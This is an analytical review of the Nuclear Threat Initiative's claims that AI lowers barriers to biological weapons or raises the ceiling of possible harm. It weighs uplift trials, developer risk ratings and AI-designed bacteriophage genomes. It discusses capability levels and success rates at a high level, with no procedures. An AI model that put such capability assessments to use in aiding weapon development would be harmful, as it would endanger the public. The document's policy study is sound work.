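# NTI's position in the debate over AI uplift for biological weapons

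## What uplift means and where NTI stands

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Its biosecurity team, Global Biological Policy and Programs (known as NTI | bio), works with governments, companies, universities and international bodies to prevent biological catastrophes. Before it turned to artificial intelligence (AI), the team worked on safeguards for synthetic DNA and helped establish the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

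Since 2023 NTI | bio has argued that AI could help people make biological weapons, and that safeguards should be in place before anyone has proved how much it could help. The argument covers two main kinds of software. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text and answers questions in ordinary language, so almost anyone can use it. A biodesign tool learns from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, and specialists use it to design proteins and other biological parts. NTI called AI that helps people engineer living systems "AI-bio" in 2023 and has called it "AIxBio" since about 2024.

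### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with an AI tool than with the best alternative, which is usually the internet alone. A chatbot that answers a hard virology question gives no uplift to a person who would have found the same answer with a search engine in ten minutes.

In an exercise that caused some alarm, students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to pandemic pathogens within an hour. Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that no second group had tried to find the same information on the internet, so nobody could tell how much of the result was due to the chatbots. He asked for studies with that comparison.

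Even with a proper comparison, stating the result as a ratio can give the opposite impression from stating it as a difference. Suppose that on a hard task, 1 in 100 novices succeed with the internet and 3 in 100 succeed with a chatbot. The chatbot triples the success rate, but the increase is only 2 percentage points, and 97 in 100 still fail. Suppose that on an easier task, success rises from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100. The ratio is only 1.5, but the increase is 20 points, ten times as large. The first task looks more worrying by ratio and the second by difference.

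The difference is more useful for estimating how many more people would succeed out of a thousand who try, which is 20 on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. The ratio may be more useful if the task is one step in a long project. If the steps are independent, their chances multiply, so tripling the chance of one step triples the chance of the whole. But tripling a chance of one in a million still gives only three in a million. In a trial with 100 people in each group, one success against three could easily be due to luck, so the trial could correctly report both a threefold ratio and no statistically significant effect.

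Uplift also differs from risk. In an August overview of a working group it runs with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, NTI (2026) distinguished findings about what a model or system can do, whether safeguards hold, and how AI changes human performance. It added that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. This is a significant concession, because NTI wants governments to act on that risk. Beyond any improvement measured in a study, risk depends on whether the people AI helps want to harm anyone and have the money, materials and workspace to do it.

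### More people, or worse harm

NTI claims that AI lowers barriers, letting more people cause harm that is already possible, and that it raises the ceiling, making possible a harm worse than anything found in nature or achievable without AI. NTI's first report on the subject, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), shows both effects in a diagram adapted from Sandbrink. In the diagram, lowering barriers increases the number of actors who could misuse biology, on the horizontal axis, and raising the ceiling increases the magnitude of the harm they could do, on the vertical axis.

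Sandbrink argued that language models mainly bring existing knowledge within reach of more people, while design tools mainly extend what already capable groups can do. Without either, most individuals cannot obtain biological agents and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. With both, more people gain those extended capabilities, the outcome that worried Sandbrink most. The difference between the tools may not last, because design tools could also lower barriers if their designs start to work without laboratory testing, and a chatbot could become the usual way for non-specialists to operate them.

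The diagram sketches an argument and has no units on either axis. Readers can't use it, or Sandbrink's original, to estimate how large the changes it depicts would be. Sandbrink drew the original for a world in which nobody deploys safeguards, and described the risks as still largely speculative.

The distinction determines which evidence bears on which claim. Researchers can test the claim about barriers by recruiting novices, giving half of them an AI tool and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial of this kind, traces the concern it tests to Sandbrink's paper and to a 2025 statement from NTI's own forum. The claim about the ceiling is harder to test. It concerns things that nobody can do without AI, so the baseline is zero by definition and there is no ratio to report. A trial in which novices gain nothing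 from a chatbot does not bear on that claim, and an impressive protein design from a specialist laboratory is no evidence that novices are any closer to a weapon.

### NTI's documents from 2023 to 2026

NTI's tone has hardened since 2023, though not steadily, and it varies as much by type of document as by year. Much of what people take to be NTI's view actually comes from interviewees, signatories or a consultant.

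Five people wrote the October 2023 report. Three worked for NTI, including Jaime Yassif, the vice president who led NTI | bio. The other two were Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Nicole Wheeler, then at the University of Birmingham. The five interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biotechnology and related fields, then discussed preliminary findings with them and others at an online workshop. They did not seek a consensus. The report's findings draw heavily on the interviewees' views, but its recommendations are the authors' alone.

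Many interviewees expected language models to increase the number of people able to cause harm. Others said that the same information was available elsewhere, and that a malicious actor would need skills and resources a chatbot could not supply. Carter and colleagues reported significant uncertainty about whether or when design tools could reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. They found broad agreement only that the new tools would let a wide range of users engineer biology, and so were likely to pose some risk.

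The paper's recommendations are much more urgent. It called for an international forum, a new and faster style of national regulation, and laws requiring DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. It also called for addressing risks before they had fully materialised. The interviews did not establish that the danger had arrived, and the paper did not claim that they had. Its case rested on the speed of change, the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of predicting either, and this is still the core of NTI's case.

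NTI set up the *AIxBio Global Forum*, which first met in 2024 and whose members now include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and the research institute RAND. In July 2025 the forum issued NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, the text that critics and researchers most often treat as NTI's position. It says that AI capabilities are "likely to lower barriers", but only that they "could raise the ceiling". On the second point, the signatories added that without sufficient guardrails, designing pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could be feasible within the next few years, although they called the timeline uncertain. They also warned that AI could weaken defences such as outbreak detection, medical treatments and DNA synthesis screening.

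The claim about barriers divided interviewees in 2023, but the 2025 public statement treated it as probable. The change is due partly to better models and partly to the method, since interviews record disagreement while a public statement includes only people willing to sign it. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* reported more than 35 signatories and listed NTI's own recommendations separately from the signed text. The list has since grown to 43 names, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They signed as individuals, with affiliations given for identification only.

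Sandbrink also signed, as did four of the five people who wrote the 2023 report. The paper, the report and the statement agree partly because their authors and signatories overlap, so they are not three independent assessments.

NTI went further in its own name the same year. In February 2025 it ran a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference, in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had engineered with the help of AI. The scenario had more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. NTI's resulting report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, called such misuse "a plausible near-term risk". An exercise like this can show how officials would respond and where their plans fail, but not how likely an attack is, because the organisers decide in advance that it succeeds.

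Yassif, who signed the 2025 statement as an individual, stepped down as vice president at the end of that year. According to NTI's staff page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, Yassif then advised the team as a consultant and is now listed as former staff. Other people therefore wrote most of the 2026 documents, so it is hard to tell whether differences from earlier documents reflect a change in NTI's views or just a new writer.

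Two of them are Horizon Scans, reviews of where the technology stands and where it may go over the next three years. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, the reviews are done every six months and draw on published literature, input from some 10 to 20 experts, and comments on the draft from one of the forum's working groups. Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions, an outside consultant who had also signed the 2025 statement, wrote the scans.

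The first scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, appeared in March 2026 and drew on 21 experts. Teran described the field as at a "critical juncture" and expected the next 18 months to be pivotal for oversight. The scan also discusses the technology's limits at length, including poor data, the complexity of biology and the inability of models to reason far beyond their training examples. Experts disagreed over whether new whole-genome models were revolutionary or underwhelming. Some thought biology already had enough data and lacked only a clever enough model, but others flatly rejected that view.

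NTI's second scan, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), came out in May and is even calmer. It opens with "steady, incremental progress" and describes the early uplift studies as a mixed picture. But the interviews and research ended at the start of April, before Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models later that month. A late addition discusses those models under a heading that refers to step-changes, so readers can quote the scan to support the view that progress is incremental or the view that it is abrupt.

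Several of the experts in that scan complained that the field had produced many evaluation results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without such a threshold, a regulator cannot tell how to respond to a measured uplift of 2 points or 20. The complaint also applies to NTI, because its call for early safeguards does not specify how much uplift would justify which restriction.

Teran's article introducing the second scan on NTI's website is more insistent than the scan itself. Teran argued that advances that seem incremental individually are significant together, and NTI's headline was about accelerating capabilities and urgent oversight. The article and both scans conclude that governance is falling behind.

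In September 2026, after Anthropic published cases of attempted misuse of its models, two NTI staff members wrote under their own names. One of them, David Stiefel, a director at NTI | bio, argued in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks are real but manageable. Stiefel also wrote in passing that most experts had already concluded that advancing AI would likely lower barriers, and linked to the 2025 statement as support. This overstates the evidence, because the statement shows that several dozen prominent people hold this view but was not a survey of the field. NTI's own interviews in 2023 had found experts divided over how much language models would matter.

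Two weeks later, Nathan Paxton, a senior director, took a different position in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. He was more concerned with what governments intend, and what their rivals believe they intend, than with what AI lets a novice do. A state's beliefs about its rivals' intentions could push it towards biological weapons regardless of the results of uplift trials.

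## Language models: RAND's 2024 study, later trials and NTI's reading

NTI made fairly modest claims about LLMs in its 2023 report. Carter and colleagues wrote that a malicious person with little expertise in biology could use a chatbot to learn about pathogens capable of catastrophic harm. The chatbot could also point that person to public information on obtaining them, and to equipment, facilities and contractors. But the person would still need money, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. Carter and colleagues also thought the models of the time were unlikely to produce a toxin or pathogen design that nobody had published.

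The interviewees disagreed about how much LLMs would matter. Some doubted that a chatbot would add much to a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. Chatbots also made things up, and novices would have trouble noticing. Other experts pointed out that a model could help design an experiment and suggest why it failed, which might reduce the skill a person needed.

The report also described someone trained in one field, such as molecular biology, who wants to move into another, such as virology. This person may have access to a laboratory and know how to work in one, and is more likely to spot a wrong answer. Carter and colleagues thought such people could find the information without an LLM, but that an LLM might make the search easier. Researchers have mostly tested complete novices instead.

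### RAND's test of attack planning

In January 2024 RAND published an experiment that bore directly on the disagreement about search engines. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, had teams of three researchers pose as attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B.

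The main results are based on these 12 teams. Some accounts give the number as 15 because they include three more teams, all with chatbots, that worked on one of the scenarios. Two of the extra teams had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. The third had extensive experience with LLMs but no background in biology or operations.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology was feasible, and the security experts judged the operation. Mouton and colleagues then multiplied the two scores and took the square root. This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets 2.2 overall, while one that scores 3 for both gets 3.0.

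Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A averaged 3.64 and teams with LLM B averaged 2.96, but neither difference from the internet-only teams was statistically significant. None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough for an effective attack.

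A team's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32 among the internet-only teams and from 1.98 to 5.11 among the eight main teams with chatbots. The two extra teams with little knowledge of biology scored 2.12 and 1.25. The team of LLM specialists got the highest score, 5.24, but judging from the chat logs, this was probably because it read the scientific literature carefully. It also finished late and missed the formal scoring process, in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average. With a similar deduction, it would have scored below the best of the 12 main teams.

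Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs available in summer 2023. The comparison between groups can't support that conclusion alone, because only four teams worked without a chatbot. The authors estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. The low scores in every group are better support, as are the chat logs, where the authors found nothing that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet. They cautioned that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

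RAND tested the models only with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet, and RAND thought this probably explained why those teams scored much the same as the internet-only teams. The safeguards may therefore explain part of the result, which if anything supports NTI's call for them. RAND did not estimate how far the models were from being useful.

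The study provides even less evidence about novices, who are central to NTI's concern. The two teams with little biology experience both had chatbots, and no similar team worked with the internet alone, so the study can't show whether the chatbots helped them.

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to the broader conclusion that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because the study had tested whether people could write a plan, not whether they could carry it out. The same objection applies to the claim in RAND's abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". In the body of the report, Mouton and colleagues stated that they had left out execution, including the laboratory work, and that they expected it to be harder than planning. That difficulty could make help with planning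 less important, but leaving out execution also means that the study would have missed any help a chatbot could give in the laboratory. Walsh added that plans can fail for different reasons, which an overall score hides, and that RAND had not named the models, so it was hard to know how far the result applied to others.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 for the experts, who had a version that did not refuse to answer, and by 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after a correction that critics disputed.

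Companies have since replaced the models used in both experiments several times, so neither result is much evidence of what a current chatbot could add.

### Trials with newer models

RAND treated the question as still open. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* article that RAND later posted on its website, described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how GPT-4o could help people with standard biological experiments. Los Alamos researchers then published a small pilot study of another OpenAI model, ChatGPT o1, titled *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material. The volunteers had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein.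 Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, against one of the five without it. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. That makes four with ChatGPT and two without it, although the paper gives the total without it as three.

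Experts also stepped in when volunteers got stuck, so the results are not a clean measure of what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that studies like theirs should focus on observing how people use the models, because the groups will usually be too small for statistical tests. While designing the study, they had already found that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could handle video and audio, often produced instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

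*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Researchers led by a group called Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the results than they were in RAND's study.

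Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with LLMs greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because so few people succeeded. Suppose that LLMs double the chance of success, from about 6.5% to 13%, and that the trial turns out as expected, with 10 successes among the 77 people with LLMs and 5 among the 76 without. If LLMs had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to them about one time in seven. The usual standard for statistical significance is one in 20, so the result would not be significant even though the effect was real. With 5 successes in the internet group, the LLM group would need 13 to meet the standard.

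The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the LLM group, 69% of people completed the cell culture task, against 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the LLM group. Because so few people had finished the tasks, the researchers later added an analysis that pooled the data across tasks. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely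 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A very large benefit for novices using those models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite plausible, and it could matter more over a project with many steps.

As the weeks passed, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but participants who used them more did no better at it. The models also often made mistakes on DNA assembly. Because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, the trial could not test most of the other barriers on NTI's 2023 list.

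LLMs made a much bigger difference to work done only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. It reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

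However, 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large improvement, and even the bottom of the interval for the odds ratio is well above 1. But the novices with LLMs were still wrong most of the time.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. According to Zhang and colleagues, its creators had found that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. In the new study, novices scored 5.1% on the test with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs. Experts without LLMs scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the eight sets, LLMs alone did better than novices using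 them, so the novices were not getting all the help the LLMs could give.

Novices did no better with LLMs on one long virology task, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspected that giving everyone the key scientific paper in advance had removed most of the LLMs' advantage. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But this result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to answer.

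The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people, all from outside the sciences, did the six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Zhang and colleagues also went beyond their evidence in suggesting that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study did laboratory work. More worryingly, nearly 90% of the participants with LLMs gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty, whereas RAND's teams complained mainly that LLM A refused to help.

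### NTI's reading and the developers' ratings

The "mixed picture" in NTI's Spring 2026 Horizon Scan refers to these three newer studies. The scan reported no significant uplift in the Cambridge trial, higher completion rates but too few participants at Los Alamos, and substantial uplift on computer-based tasks. It interpreted the Cambridge result as suggesting that tacit knowledge was still a significant barrier as of mid-2025. The low success rate in both groups supports this, but the lack of a significant difference between them is only weak evidence that LLMs don't lower the barrier. The scan also left out the trial's signs of a modest benefit.

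The scan also described these studies as "substantially more informative than typical benchmarking", because they measure whether a model's high scores turn into real gains for its users. For example, a model could outperform most virologists on the written questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, yet novices with the leading models of mid-2025 rarely completed the core laboratory tasks. The argument applies less well to the study by Zhang and colleagues, which mostly measured how people with LLMs did on benchmarks.

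NTI's 2023 report came out before RAND's study, and the Spring 2026 scan does not mention the study. Mouton and colleagues found that the most troubling chatbot answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet, much as the sceptics among NTI's interviewees had argued. RAND and NTI both expected the models to improve. They differed mainly over what to do in the meantime: RAND recommended monitoring and better tests, while NTI wanted companies and governments to start introducing safeguards. RAND's result does not support NTI's 2023 statement that AI was "already lowering barriers to engineering biology", but it doesn't refute it either, since planning an attack is only a small part of what that statement covers.

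According to the scan, Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their April 2026 models could give meaningful uplift to people with some technical background, but could not match expert help with novel catastrophic weapons. Anthropic repeated this judgment in June in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having passed its "CB-1" threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2", which concerns new ones. It added that the CB-2 judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

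Anthropic gave the later Claude Mythos 5.1 the same ratings, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted how much the judgment depended on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated CB-2 test that its authors knew of dated from May 2026.

OpenAI uses different categories. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. This is below the "Critical" rating that OpenAI (2026) gave the model for cybersecurity.

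These ratings don't measure uplift. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help when it gave that earlier product the High rating and turned on the matching safeguards. That approach is close to what NTI has asked for since 2023. Anthropic's CB-1 rating concerns people with a basic technical background, who may be closer to the partly trained users in NTI's 2023 report than to the novices in the two laboratory trials. Those trials therefore can't confirm or refute the rating. They also used models at least a year older than those the companies were rating in late 2026.

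## Biodesign tools and automated laboratories: NTI's claim about worse harms

RAND's 2024 study did not test NTI's claim that AI could make the worst possible biological attacks more harmful. It tested chatbots rather than biodesign tools, and a workable plan using a well-known pathogen could have earned full marks.

### The claim in 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Carter and colleagues wrote that biodesign tools, unlike the LLMs of the time, may be able to generate designs for toxins or pathogens not found in nature, some more harmful than natural versions. They also described obstacles to this. Users needed the expertise to specify what they wanted in terms the software could process, such as the positions of atoms in a protein. Only a fraction of designs worked, so someone had to make and test many. Data linking biological sequences to their functions were scarce, and models could predict that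 a mutation would break a protein but not that it would give the protein a new function.

Errors also compound when a design has many new parts. Experts told Carter and colleagues that 20 to 50% of designs succeeded in the tasks where protein tools did best. If each new part independently has a 50% chance of working, a design with 11 of them has about a one in 2,000 chance of working. A tool that is good at designing single proteins could therefore still be very unlikely to design a working virus.

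The interviewees disagreed about how long these limits would last. Some expected that within five years, tools would design sequences and functions unlike those in nature. The signatories of NTI's 2025 statement warned that without guardrails, pathogens worse than natural ones could be feasible "within the next few years", but they gave no probability. They noted that current models could design individual molecules, and that future ones might design groups of molecules that work together, or whole genomes. They also acknowledged that building a virus from an AI design is "not trivial", though they thought it was getting easier. In the scenario they considered especially damaging, a sophisticated attacker designs, makes and releases a new agent.

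### What the tools can design

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made a more detailed assessment the same year in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It considered three tasks of increasing difficulty. The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but that the resulting threat would probably be local. For making an existing pathogen more virulent, tools might model a few specific features, but they lacked data and could not capture the many interactions involved. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Toxin design, the only task the tools could clearly do, was therefore the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe on the scale NTI has in mind.

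The committee did not try to forecast when this would change. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which new datasets or capabilities should prompt them to act. For example, agencies should assess the risk of weapons development if a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate. NTI wants safeguards in place before such a capability appears.

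A result close to that example soon followed. Researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute used genome models called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. In NTI's first Horizon Scan, Teran reported that the work produced 302 new versions of a virus, 16 of which were viable. King, Driscoll and colleagues published the work in *Science* in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

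According to The New York Times (2026), Evo had generated about 700,000 candidates, and the researchers made DNA for 285 of those that looked most promising. The success rate was 5.3% for the 302 designs in NTI's account, or 5.6% for the 285 that the researchers built. The rate for the remaining candidates is unknown.

The natural virus that served as the template has 11 genes, so roughly one success in 19 is far better than the one in 2,000 in the calculation above. But Evo's designs stayed close to natural ones rather than combining 11 unfamiliar parts, and the researchers had given it extra training on about 15,000 relatives of a virus that scientists have studied for almost a century. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford, told The New York Times that the new viruses were not radically new.

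Some of the working viruses multiplied faster than the template, and some could infect bacteria that had become resistant to it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, pointed out that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, so natural evolution may have helped to finish the designs. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary LLMs, because researchers had to test the genomes one by one and few of them worked.

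Whether this overturns the National Academies' conclusion depends on what counts as designing a virus from scratch. Evo generated whole genomes, but it relied on a template and on plentiful data about close relatives. The experiment shows that whole-genome design can sometimes work where such data exist. It also shows that an AI design can beat its natural template on a laboratory measure, which is a small step towards NTI's claim. But that claim also concerns how easily a pathogen spreads among people and how ill it makes them, and the committee found the data on those traits inadequate.

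Evo's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The model performed poorly on proteins from such viruses, according to *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article on the website of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, praised this safeguard but warned that others could partly undo it. How easily they could do this was an open question. Inglesby also signed NTI's 2025 statement.

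A 5% success rate is hardly "predictable", but it is high enough to give an agency following the if-then strategy reason to begin an assessment. It is less clear that any agency is required to begin one. The US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against high-risk research the week before the *Science* paper appeared, but told The New York Times that the policy did not prohibit computer-based work "unless it involves an entity of concern". Hanke pointed out that there was no agreed way to judge whether a virus nobody has seen before is such an entity. This is a practical argument for NTI's preference for preparing early, since a trigger is of little use if nobody has decided who should respond to it.

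Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, went further than the National Academies on the middle task, modifying existing viruses. Kaelber, who studies AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, argued that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change what an existing virus does, though the tools cannot invent a new one from scratch. The main example was a company that used AI to give a harmless, non-replicating virus a new ability to deliver gene therapy in mice.

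Kaelber also explained that better designs reduce the resources needed because teams have fewer to test. In 2022 perhaps one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked, so a team would have had to test a thousand on average to find one that did. By 2025 about half worked, so a team needed to test only two on average. This could allow small groups to do such work, but binding is a single property that a laboratory can measure quickly. Progress may be much slower for properties that depend on a whole organism and its host.

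NTI's scans contain good reasons to expect that. Teran reported that training data are biased towards well-studied organisms and common proteins, and are scarcest for the rare cases most relevant to both breakthroughs and misuse. In the second scan, NTI reported that biological models still performed poorly on cases that differ significantly from their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Large general models also did worse than specialised ones on specific tasks, although further training might close the gap.

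This weakness matters for the claim about worse harms because a pathogen far more dangerous than any in nature would, by definition, lie outside the natural examples from which the models learn. The bacteriophage result suggests that modest improvements on nature may be possible without going far beyond those examples. The evidence for larger improvements is much weaker, and the first scan predicted that extrapolation would remain difficult over the next two to five years.

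### LLM agents as operators of design software

NTI's two claims both apply to LLM agents, which are LLMs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, including running other software. Carter and colleagues reported in 2023 that connecting chatbots to biodesign tools could make the tools usable by people with considerably less expertise. A user could describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the technical settings to the chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, similarly describes how an agent could choose the right tool, explain how to use it, translate its inputs and outputs, and help when something went wrong.

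RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested the early stages of this with agents built on seven leading LLMs. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool could perform a stated function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what it required. Refusals were common on the riskier questions, but they don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

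The agents then tried to operate two tools on simple exercises. They could run both, but most could not do so consistently, and success depended on the protein involved. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working without supervision. Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. Extra detail did not reliably help, and many models seemed to do worse with it on one task. The leading closed models, which users cannot download, frequently refused tasks involving viral proteins.

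Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use and that the agents' design abilities deserve closer testing. Steph Guerra, a co-author, had signed NTI's 2025 statement. The conclusion is reasonable, but the study had no group working without an agent, so it didn't measure uplift. It also supports NTI's claim about barriers more than its claim about worse harms, because even an agent that operated a design tool perfectly would be limited by the tool's success rate and its weakness on unfamiliar biology.

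Developers' caution may not slow this for long. Some experts told NTI in early 2026 that companies seemed to have paused the aggressive integration of LLMs with outside biological tools. By mid-April, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model with an add-on that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, though only for approved users.

### Cloud laboratories and closed loops

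A design is only a computer file until someone physically produces it. The National Academies' committee found that AI tools do not necessarily make this step easier, but that automated laboratories might. In 2023, Carter and colleagues reported that only parts of biological research could be automated, and that robots struggled with unfamiliar equipment and mammalian cells.

NTI's first scan described the technology as much more promising, and therefore more worrying. Teran wrote that cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions and machines do much of the work, were "dramatically lowering barriers to experimentation". Fully automated biology might arrive within a decade, which would also remove the trained staff who might notice that an experiment was dangerous.

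The second scan qualified this considerably. It described a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at the company Ginkgo Bioworks in a closed loop, with the results of each round guiding the next, but all the experiments had the single aim of lowering the cost of making protein without living cells. Experts told NTI that cloud laboratories were still largely "monomodular", able to automate particular workflows but not to move between tasks as a human researcher does. The scan called the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and work in the laboratory a significant constraint.

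A closed loop can also improve only what its machines can measure. They can measure a protein's yield thousands of times a week, but not how a virus would spread through a population.

NTI has not been consistent about when more powerful loops will arrive. In its first scan, it expected closed-loop discovery systems within 6 to 18 months. In its second, it put loops that also retrain the AI model two to five years away, and warned that they could produce rapid, compounding gains and remove the need for laboratory expertise. But in the article introducing the second scan, Teran expected closed-loop systems capable of compounding gains to emerge "in the coming months". The two-to-five-year estimate fits better with the limits the scan's experts described.

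### Screening, managed access and open science

NTI's nearer-term worry is that proteins redesigned with AI could weaken DNA synthesis screening. Screening is currently voluntary, but the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026, would require it by law. Teran welcomed the bill but argued that screening should consider what a sequence might do as well as whether it matches a known threat.

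NTI's main remedy for the design tools themselves is managed access. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposed a platform where only legitimate users could run the tools, along with research into who uses them and why. The paper also suggested leaving virus and toxin data out of training, as Evo's developers did for viruses that infect humans.

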